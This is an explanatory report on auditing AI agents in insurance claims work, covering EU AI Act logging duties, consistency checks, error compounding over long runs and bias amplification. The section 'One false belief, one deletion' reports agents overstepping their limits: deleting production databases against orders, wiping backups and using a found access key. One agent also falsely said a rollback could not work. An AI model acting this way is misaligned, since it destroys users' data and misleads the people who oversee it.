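None of these duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Even after the new dates, the duties probably won't cover the kitchen claim. Annex III mentions insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, and an agent that settles household claims does neither.

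Late standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

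Two logging standards are nearly finished. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* gives its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs. An earlier draft, summarised in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), called for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries would include errors, retries, fallbacks, timestamps and the component involved. Such a log would show the rejected payment that the insurer's agent then split in two. But the draft set no fixed format and covered AI systems in general, not agents specifically.

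The agent-specific work is less mature. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, proposes seven minimum audit fields for agents and requires tamper-evident records. Zhao points out that the list includes the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. For a payment, the log would lack the payee and the amount. A July draft on AI documentation from the US standards institute NIST covers data sets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no defined place for an approval gate. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system logs alone can't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight that such logs don't capture.

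Few organisations seem ready. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries, run by Splunk, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in the results. Of those surveyed, 85% thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. Another question found that 56% couldn't measure the quality of their agents' output. About half said their monitoring tools weren't built for AI, and 38% said their organisation hadn't decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent. These are people's own estimates, mostly about agents that look for the causes of technical faults, and no one asked them to reconstruct an actual decision. The share who could do so may well be lower than 58%. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,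 reports that most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping logs but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anybody knows how to retrieve the logs.

### One model, asked several times

One argument for using a single model is that when models A, B and C each answer once and disagree, the auditor can't tell whether the models consistently differ or one gave an unusual answer by chance. Asking one model the same question repeatedly isolates the variation due to chance.

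Suppose the insurer runs the kitchen file through its model ten times at a temperature above zero before it sends out any payment or refusal. Seven of the answers are to pay 1,650 euros, two are to refuse and one is to pay the full 1,900. A method called self-consistency takes the most common answer, here 1,650 euros, and its 70% share is a rough measure of confidence. The method also helps to answer the auditor's fifth question, whether the system would do the same again.

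Counting works for amounts. It fails for written reasons, because a model rarely words the same reason the same way twice. Semantic entropy gets round this by first grouping answers that have the same meaning, usually with a language model that judges whether each of two answers implies the other. In the simplest version, if $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

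For the ten answers above, this gives

$$H = -(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

The score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ if all ten differ in meaning. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would score 3.32 even if they all meant "pay 1,650 because of the deductible". The insurer can send any claim that scores above half a bit to a handler, which would include the kitchen claim. Under that rule, a claim with one dissenting answer in ten scores 0.47 and passes, while a claim with two identical dissents scores 0.72 and goes to a handler.

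Ten samples take more calls than the panel's four, so this option is cheaper only if the insurer settles for three or four samples, which give a much coarser estimate. The grouping step also adds another model judgement, although a narrow one.

A bigger problem is that the method can't detect an error the model makes consistently. A model that misreads the policy the same way every time will score 0, because low entropy shows only that its answer is stable. Supporters reply that a panel has the same problem whenever its models share a misreading, and how often they do is an empirical question. They would use a source other than a model to check whether the answer is correct.

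### What one context keeps

A single agent that handles a claim from start to finish has everything it has read in one history. Once several agents share the work, each passes on a message, and the message is shorter than what the sender knew. Information theory puts a ceiling on what can get through. If $X$ stands for the facts of the claim, $H$ for the first agent's history and $M$ for a message written from that history alone, then

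$$I(X;M) \le I(X;H)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The message can't contain more about the claim than the history did, and usually contains less. Perhaps the first agent noticed that the plumber's invoice mentions a burst hose, thought it unimportant and left it out. The agent that decides on coverage would then never learn of the one detail that rules out a slow leak. An auditor would also have to work out which agent knew what, and when.

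This argument applies more strongly to chains of agents than to Bandara and colleagues' panel, which is designed to give the reasoning model the original input as well as the answers. But it also applies to their podcast workflow, which departs from that design.

The inequality also describes only the information available to the model, and a detail in a long history may have no effect on the decision. The context is not always as continuous as supporters suggest, because harnesses shorten long histories. An insurer that relies on this argument should log each shortening as a separate event.

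### Mixing models or resampling the best one

Researchers have compared the two designs directly on plain question answering. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a question and passed all the answers to further models, layer by layer, until one wrote the final version. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, against 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. This result seemed to favour using a variety of models.

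*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gains came from using different models. Its method, Self-MoA, keeps the final merging step but feeds it several answers from the single best model. On AlpacaEval, a two-layer mixture of six models scored 59.1%. Six answers from the strongest of those models, merged by the same model as in the mixture, scored 65.7%. The strongest model scored 53.1% with a single answer, so merging helped in both cases, but it helped less when the answers came from different models. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4-based grader to compare answers, so it measures preference more than truth.

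The second experiment used three small models with different strengths on questions with right and wrong answers. The questions covered general knowledge (MMLU), predicting what short programs do (CRUX) and competition mathematics (MATH). The merging step received six answers for every score except the mathematics score in the last row, where it received three. Scores are percentages correct.

| Set-up | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
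|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, asked once | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of 13 mixtures on each test | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Best model resampled, general model merges | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Best model resampled, same model merges | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On programs and mathematics, all 13 mixtures did worse than the best single model asked once. The result also depends on which model merges the answers. On mathematics, the specialist scored 69.6 with a single answer, but the score fell to 68.4 when a weaker generalist merged six of its answers. When the specialist merged them itself, resampling beat mixing, but improved on the single answer by only 0.2 points.

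Li and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between the quality of the answers and their diversity. Across roughly 70 mixtures per test, they fitted

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

where $t$ is the final score, $q$ the average accuracy of the models that propose answers and $d$ the diversity of those answers, with $q$ and $d$ both scaled to standard deviations. Both helped on every test, and quality helped more. On program prediction, one standard deviation of quality was worth about 4.5 points and one of diversity about 1.4. Adding a weaker model buys diversity and pays for it in quality, usually at a loss.

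Mixing models can beat resampling one model when the models are about equally good overall but good at different things. On a blend of all three tests, with no label showing which test a question came from, two of the 13 mixtures beat resampling the best all-round model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. In another trial, the researchers first merged 30 answers from one model. Adding a second model of similar ability then raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding one that was 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%.

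The insurer can judge whether a panel would help by comparing the models on its own settled claims. If one model is clearly better than the others, a panel will probably do worse than that model alone. If three perform about equally well, a panel may do slightly better than any one of them. The models in these experiments are two generations old and mostly small, and none of them had to take actions, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. Self-MoA also merges several answers, so it needs much of the computation a panel does, but it takes them all from one model instead of assuming they should come from different ones.

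### Checks against something other than a model

An external check compares an answer with something that isn't a model's opinion: a source document, a database, the result of running a program. Li and colleagues note that where such a check exists, as it does in much of mathematics and programming, simply trying several times raises the success rate considerably. A small calculation makes the reason clear. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gets three independent attempts. A majority vote is sure of the right answer only if at least two attempts are right:

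$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$$

A check that always recognises a right answer needs only one:

$$1 - 0.4^3 \approx 0.94$$

In practice, repeated attempts by one model aren't independent. If the model misreads a clause every time, no number of attempts will produce the right answer. But a good check will reject every attempt, whereas a vote among them would approve the wrong answer unanimously.

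In the kitchen case, ordinary code could run these checks before anything reaches the customer:

1. Search the policy for the exclusion that the agent quotes, word for word. The invented slow-leak clause fails here.
2. Recompute the amount. An invoice of 1,900 less a deductible of 250 gives 1,650.
3. Compare the date of the damage with the period of cover, and look in the payments database for an earlier claim on the same invoice.

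The first check would have caught the same error as the three-model panel, using a text search instead of three more model calls. Anyone can repeat the search and get the same result, so it gives an auditor firmer evidence than an opinion. The *Hearsay* experiment also supports this kind of check in a different setting, because comparing a record with a separate ledger exposed changes that careful readers of the record missed.

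Checks like these work best on facts that someone has already written down. Suppose the policy did contain an exclusion for slow leaks, and the agent applied it to a hose that burst overnight. The refusal would be wrong even though the quotation was genuine and the arithmetic correct. Whether damage was gradual or sudden is a matter of interpretation, and Zhao likewise says that log fields can't settle rules that depend on meaning. This is the strongest argument against relying on one model, because a second model might catch the first one's mistake. Supporters of the single model would send such claims to a person. Their case then depends on how many claims the checks leave unresolved, and on whether the model's own uncertainty identifies the ones that need human review.

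## Do hallucinations multiply as an agent acts?

Small error rates add up over a long task, even if no error ever causes another. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened at the steps before. The chance of getting two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance of getting $t$ steps right is

$$P(\text{no error in } t \text{ steps}) = p^t$$

With $p = 0.99$ and 100 steps, this gives $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step would finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time.

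To use this as a success rate, one has to assume that the error rate never changes, that errors are independent, and that any single error ruins the task because the agent never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from similar assumptions to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But they draw a more hopeful conclusion. If $H$ is the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to $s$, then $p^H = s$, and taking logarithms gives

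$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, the feasible task length is about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. Raising $p$ by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If the agent or an outside check catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance that a 100-step run ends without one is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. This assumes that errors are repaired before later steps use the wrong results, that every error is equally likely to be caught, and that the check leaves correct steps unchanged. If it also spoiled one correct step in a thousand, the chance would drop from 90% to 82%.

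The kitchen claim has only five steps, but at 99% accuracy per step the agent would still make a mistake in about one such claim in twenty. Some of those mistakes would go into customer records that later runs read.

### Errors that cause errors

At a constant error rate, errors accumulate but don't multiply. If the rate is 1% per step, a 100-step run contains one error on average. If the first error raises the rate to 5% for the remaining steps, the average rises to about 2.5 errors per run, but the share of runs without any error stays at 37%, because the higher rate applies only to runs that have already gone wrong. An agent's rate of flawless runs therefore can't show whether its hallucinations multiply. Finding that out requires examining the steps after the first error.

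An agent's steps probably depend on each other, because its earlier output feeds into each new choice. If the insurer's agent misreads the plumber's invoice and concludes that the kitchen floor had been wet for months, it may then look for an exclusion that fits a slow leak and use it to refuse the claim.

How long the false statement lasts depends on where it ends up. If it stays in the context, it disappears when the run ends. If it is saved in the customer record, it carries over to later runs, which probably won't have the invoice that would disprove it. If it goes to another database, people and other agents may act on it without seeing the claim.

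Researchers noticed related problems before agents of this kind existed. A model trained only on correct text is first exposed to its own mistakes when it is used, a problem called exposure bias, and in 2015 Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues described hallucinations that "snowball", meaning that one false statement leads a model to make others consistent with it. That work is still relevant, but models have changed a great deal since, and false statements within one answer don't change a customer record, as an agent's errors can.

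### A running sum with planted mistakes

When a long agent run goes wrong, it's usually hard to tell whether the agent had a bad plan, lacked some fact, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues removed the first two possibilities with a task that required no planning and no facts from training. They gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they gave it a word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

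All but the smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model's first-turn accuracy was clearly higher. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, so the constant rate in the formula doesn't hold even for addition.

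A longer context alone could explain that. To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the history to control how many of the earlier totals were wrong. They then scored turn 100 by whether the model correctly updated the previous turn's total, even if that total was wrong. For example, a total that stayed off by 12 would not count as a new mistake.

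With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. They did even worse when more errors were planted in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its past answers contain mistakes. They think it comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a pattern from a few examples, with the errors becoming part of the pattern.

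Larger models stay accurate over more turns, but their own earlier errors still make them less accurate. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of planted errors rose. An insurer that upgrades to a larger model of the same kind should therefore expect fewer first mistakes, but those that occur may still lead to more.

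The remedies the researchers tried had very different results:

| Change | Result on the running-sum task |
|---|---|
| Models trained to reason before answering | Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable, even when every earlier answer was wrong |
| Ordinary models prompted to write out their reasoning | Accuracy still fell as planted errors increased |
| Prompt to recheck the previous total at each turn | Helped one model family early on, then used up its context; hardly helped the other |
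| Only the most recent turns kept in the context | Accuracy improved, and more so with fewer turns kept |
| Majority vote over several answers from one model | Small gain, well short of what written reasoning achieved |

The first row matters most for current agents, since leading models now usually reason before they answer. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for its result. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them. The software also removes earlier reasoning from the history, which may help because the model then works out each turn afresh. The reasoning the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers.

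It's less clear that this would protect the insurer. In the running-sum task, the dictionary stays in view, so a model that ignores its old answers still has everything it needs for the next update. But an agent reads a false note in a customer record as evidence. Reasoning more carefully from "the customer admitted to a leak of several months" may only produce a better-argued refusal.

Keeping a short history has a similar limit. It worked here because the last total sums up all earlier turns, but a claims agent that kept only its last few steps would soon lose the policy text. The weak result for voting is evidence against sampling one model repeatedly at each step, though it doesn't show how a vote among different models would do. The recheck prompt also failed, and some reasoning models made arithmetic errors during the check itself, which is the kind of faulty checking that lowered 90%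 to 82% above.

### A wrong number that stays wrong

A model may also repeat an old mistake indefinitely without making new ones. In October 2026, Serval studied this in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* by giving Qwen3-8B, a small model, a 400-step bookkeeping task with its reasoning mode off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. Serval scored these parts separately, which Sinha and colleagues' main score does not do.

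Without added text, the model never lost count in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Serval then put a block of irrelevant text in front of each record, and the count failed in all 20 runs. On one of the two machines used, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count. The effect on copying and adding was much smaller, and Serval could not distinguish it from zero. The count also failed in every run when the added text was relevant, a list of the codes seen so far that the model could have used to spot duplicates.

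In the next experiment, Serval introduced a single error around step 100 by adding 10 to the count in the model's last answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of 20 runs, a line stating the correct count preceded each later record, and the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

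So a false value can persist in every run even when the step that uses it is as simple as adding one. For the insurer, the equivalent is the amount already paid on a claim. If the agent takes that figure from its own earlier messages, one wrong message can distort all later payments. If the payment database supplies the figure before each step, the error should not last long. But the reminder in the experiment was always correct and was repeated at every step, so Serval did not show that a single correction would be enough.

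Duplicate detection got worse as the runs went on, even without any planted error. The model wrongly flagged a new code as a repeat once in 3,860 chances in the first half of the runs and 39 times in 3,740 in the second half. An agent that works through a long queue of invoices in one session might start to accuse honest customers of claiming twice. All of these results come from one small model on an artificial task, so they are weak evidence of how often a current claims agent would make such errors. Starting a new session for each claim would still be a simple precaution.

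### How many hallucinations would a checker catch?

The 90% figure depended on catching nine errors in ten. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AgentHallu* on whether models can do that. They collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks. The runs averaged 7.6 steps and covered questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics, as well as tasks that required tools. In 443 of them the agent reached a plausible but wrong answer. Human annotators marked the step responsible, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have been enough to produce the right answer. In one example, an agent misdefined three regions of a problem in its first step, passed the wrong definitions to a Python program, and reported the program's output as its answer.

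The researchers then gave the finished runs to 13 models. GPT-5 was best at judging whether a run contained a hallucination. It was right 70.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Finding the responsible step was harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs and GPT-5 in 32.7%, compared with 8.7% for picking a step at random.

Tool-use errors, including calls with wrong arguments and calls the agent failed to make, were the hardest to locate. On average, the five commercial models found the responsible step in only 11.6% of these cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reader can check a false statement from the text alone, but must know what state the outside system was in to judge a tool call. This is a problem for an insurer, because looking up the policy and sending the payment are both tool calls.

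GPT-5 located 42.7% of the responsible steps when it judged each step as it came, compared with 32.7% otherwise, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Checking during the run may therefore work better than checking at the end, and it can also stop the error from spreading.

These scores probably understate what a checker would catch in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the hard cases, dropping every run on which four strong models agreed about both whether it contained a hallucination and where. They also removed runs in which the agent visibly gave up. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 78% of the time, and the models date from 2025. Still, these results don't support a flat catch rate of 90%, because the rate depends heavily on the type of error, and checkers will disproportionately miss errors that look fine.

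The benchmark doesn't measure how often one hallucination causes another, but Sinha and colleagues give a rougher estimate. They read failed runs that another group had annotated in 2025, looking for agents that repeated or built on their own earlier mistakes. They found something like self-conditioning in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). They admit that judging such cases is subjective. If the estimate is roughly right, repeating or building on earlier mistakes is a common way for agents to fail, but it occurs in fewer than half of the failures on each of these tests.

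### From one hour to 27

Agents can do long tasks, which would be impossible if errors in long runs were as destructive as the simple formula suggests. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

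What the 2025 error rate would have implied for a 27-hour task depends on the shape of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. The success rate then halves with every additional horizon $H$, as in radioactive decay:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the same data about as well without a chain of steps. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, similar to the rating of a chess opponent. In the simplest version the agent's own rating is its horizon, and

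$$P(t) = \frac{H}{H+t}$$

The two curves agree at the horizon itself and differ widely beyond it.

| Task length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success with length as a rating |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 80% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 33% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |
| 27 times the horizon | 1 in 134 million | 3.6% |

The error rate of early 2025 clearly no longer applies, because newer models complete 27-hour tasks half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon would almost never do so on the first curve, and rarely on the second. The newer models' exact horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But even if the horizon were only 12 hours, an agent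 with a one-hour horizon would complete a task of that length about once in 4,000 attempts on the first curve.

That doesn't yet show that agents recover from errors. A model could reach the same horizon by making one twenty-seventh as many fatal errors per hour of work, or by making errors as often as before and repairing nearly all of them. METR computes horizons from the outcome of whole tasks, so the figure doesn't show which happened.

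How success falls with task length is more informative. If hallucinations led to more hallucinations, the chance of failure per unit of work should rise as a run went on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that this chance probably falls. That would be expected if agents that get past the early stages can mostly handle what follows.

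The failure rate could also fall for another reason. Suppose an agent can do half of all tasks easily and almost always fails at the rest. Most of its failures will come early, and the remaining runs will increasingly be the easy ones, so the measured failure rate will fall even if the agent never corrects a mistake. The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found on 228 tasks that difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A falling failure rate is therefore evidence against the idea that multiplying errors dominate long runs, but it doesn't refute it.

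METR's longest time horizons are also for tasks where agents can most easily recover from mistakes. An agent that writes faulty code can run the program, read the error message and try again. Models do worse on tasks without such feedback. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

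In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At 80% success, the horizons based on METR's tasks were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores from another index for this comparison, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. A gap that large would still be hard to explain by the conversion alone.

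The difference between checkable and uncheckable work probably explains much of the apparent conflict in the evidence. In the running-sum and bookkeeping tasks, the model got no feedback when it made a mistake, and errors persisted or led to more. In software, failed tests provide that feedback. Claims handling is closer to the first case. A payment to a closed account returns an error message, but a refusal based on an invented exclusion does not, and the insurer may first learn of the mistake from the customer's lawyer.

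### One false belief, one deletion

In the best-known accidents with deployed agents, a single mistake caused the damage. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live production database, although its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had ordered it to make no changes. By Lemkin's account at the time, the agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway and it worked, but the loss could have become permanent if he had believed the agent.

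A year later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for the test database and destroyed it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, quotes the agent's message in its headline. The message translates as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, so nothing stopped the deletion. The agent noticed its error only afterwards, and backups restored only part of the data.

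Access played a similar part in April 2026, when an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped the database of the startup PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an access key in code it was scanning during a routine task and used it to reach the production database. It also deleted the backups, which should have limited the damage. Whether or not the agent mistook the database for something else, no person could have stepped in within nine seconds.

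Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker, although Cyera sells data security and benefits from alarm about such cases. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the finished edit of an entire season of a Swedish reality show in October 2026. A list of accidents can't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody counts the runs in which an agent made a false assumption and soon corrected it.

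For an irreversible action, the calculation is right to make its harshest assumption, that a single error is enough to cause failure. Sinha and colleagues note that self-correction is promising where mistakes are easy to undo. In the insurer's pipeline, a wrong draft decision does no harm if the agent revises it before step 4, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. The note at step 5 is easy to delete, but someone would first have to suspect that it's false.

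### Planting a false note

A direct test would extend Serval's planted error from a counter to real agent work. An insurer could run its agent on several hundred settled claims, stopping each run at a randomly chosen step and saving the state. It would then continue from that point in two versions, one with the history unchanged and one with a true statement replaced by a plausible false one, such as a leak that lasted months instead of one night. Each version needs several repeats because runs differ by chance. Reviewers who don't know which version they are reading would check every later statement and tool call against the claim file.

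The comparison yields two rates. Let $b$ be the chance per step that a surviving false statement produces a new one, beyond the errors that occur in the unaltered version. Let $r$ be the chance per step that the agent or a check removes it. If both rates stay constant, a false statement survives for $1/r$ steps on average, so in a long enough run it produces

$$R = \frac{b}{r}$$

new ones. When $R$ is below 1, the errors die out, and one false statement leads to $1/(1-R)$ in total, counting the first. When $R$ is above 1, they multiply for as long as the run continues. With $b = 0.05$ and $r = 0.10$, $R$ is 0.5 and the total is two. If the repair rate fell to 0.04 with $b$ unchanged, $R$ would be 1.25, and the same agent would go from containing its errors to multiplying them.

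The insurer should run the test with and without a reminder from its own databases, and with the false statement either in the current context or in an old customer note. It should also count how many false statements led to a payment or a refusal before anyone removed them, because even when $R$ is low, the first error may already have reached the customer.

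## Does bias grow from step to step?

A reviewer can disprove a false customer note with one claim file, but has to compare many files to find a bias. Measuring how the bias grows is even harder, because "amplification" refers to more than one process, and each needs its own measurement.

Suppose the insurer's agent is harder on customers who write clumsy English. As claims move through the pipeline, that difference can behave in three ways:

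- It persists if one step introduces it and later steps neither add to it nor repair it.
- It accumulates if several steps each add a difference of their own.
- It feeds back if the agent writes the results into its records and later reads them as facts about the customers.

To tell a persisting bias from an accumulating one, an auditor follows both groups from stage to stage. Let $a_k$ be the share of the favoured group that remains after stage $k$, and $b_k$ the share of the other group. Then

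$$R_k = \frac{b_k}{a_k}, \qquad r_k = \frac{R_k}{R_{k-1}}, \qquad R_n = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n$$

with $R_0 = 1$. Here $r_k$ compares the two groups' pass rates at stage $k$, counting only people who got that far. A persisting bias lowers $R$ once, while an accumulating bias lowers it again and again.

Feedback shows up over successive rounds of claims. If $g_m$ is the gap in refusal rates in round $m$, the gap grows when $g_{m+1}/g_m$ is above 1. The gap may grow only because the claims changed between rounds, so the auditor also has to rerun the later claims without the earlier notes.

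### Three stages at 90%

The best-known threshold for such ratios comes from hiring. Under the US four-fifths guideline of 1978, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate usually counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 8,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs and selection has three stages. At each stage, 50% of group A and 45% of group B pass, so B's pass rate is 90% of A's.

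| After | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screen | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 |
| Online test | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.81 |
| Shortlist | 1,000 | 729 | 0.73 |

Each stage comfortably meets the guideline, but the whole process fails it. An employer that bought the three tools from three vendors could therefore have a clean report for each tool and still fail the guideline overall.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the same disparity repeats among the remaining applicants at each stage, which is not always true. If all three stages penalise clumsy English, the first may remove most of the people the later ones would have rejected, and the overall ratio could stay near 0.90. If the CV screen demanded more of group B, the group B applicants who passed it may be stronger on average and do better than group A on the test. And if the later stages use the first stage's comments, their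 ratios could fall below 0.90. An auditor therefore can't multiply ratios from separate tests of each tool, and has to follow the same applicants through every stage.

### A note that becomes a fact

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term memory bias for an inference that an agent draws once and carries into every later interaction, such as "likely low income" or "complained before". The agent then treats the inference as a fact about the person, although no original record contained it. The insurer's agent would do this if it wrote "claim poorly documented" into a record because the customer's English was clumsy.

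A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose the agent's refusal rate is $g_0$ percentage points higher for one group even without any notes, and each point of gap in one round adds $f$ points in the next through the notes. Then

$$g_{m+1} = g_0 + f g_m$$

With $g_0 = 4$ and $f = 0.5$, the gap grows from 4 points to 6, 7 and 7.5, and levels off at $g_0/(1-f) = 8$. If $f$ is 1 or more, the gap keeps growing until refusal rates hit their limits. The insurer can estimate $f$ by running the same claims with and without the old notes.

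*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes two remedies. One is a fixed instruction to ignore stereotypes and rely only on explicit qualifications and factual data. The other is a second model that checks each retrieved memory and attaches a warning if it finds bias. Both are suited to memories with openly prejudiced opinions, but a memory such as "claim poorly documented" mentions no group and looks like factual data, so both remedies could miss it.

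The loop can also run through people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers gave it 65% of the time. New participants then judged further sets and saw the classifier's answer after each of their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with the classifier to an average of 56.3% while they did, reaching 61.4% in the last block. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's, the bias didn't grow.

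The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot started from correct labels and changed 3% of them to "more sad", the classifier had a bias of exactly 3 points. When they used random labels with the same 3-point tilt, it labelled every set "more sad". A classifier that can't tell the cases apart gets the best score by always giving the more common answer. An insurer whose past decisions on borderline claims were inconsistent should be wary of training a model on them.

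An insurer should be just as wary of training a model on the model's own output. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests this kind of loop with biographies from 28 professions, labelled by gender. It compares models trained on human-written biographies with models trained on synthetic ones. Each round of training either starts from a fresh base model or continues with the same one, which can help separate bias that passes through the data from bias that builds up inside one model. An insurer that regularly fine-tuned its agent on the agent's own decisions would be continuing with the same model.

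### Bias along a chain of agents

The results in this section concern how judgements shift. The agents chose between texts, answered multiple-choice questions or predicted outcomes from tables, and Glickman and Sharot's classifier only labelled images. No experiment let an agent act on a real system, for example by paying or refusing a claim.

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, measured bias agent by agent. They took 70 scenarios, such as a kidney transplant or a visa application, from an existing benchmark by the AI company Anthropic and gave each one three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent split 100% of its preference among the candidates and gave a reason, which later agents could read. Bias here means any departure from an even split, measured with the Gini coefficient. For three candidates, this is the largest share minus the smallest:

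$$G = p_{\max} - p_{\min}$$

A 60/20/20 split scores 0.4 and a 70/20/10 split scores 0.6, so moving from the first to the second is an amplification of 1.5. (Both scores are a third lower in the paper's worked example, but the ratio is the same.) Total amplification at a given layer is that layer's average score divided by the first agent's average score.

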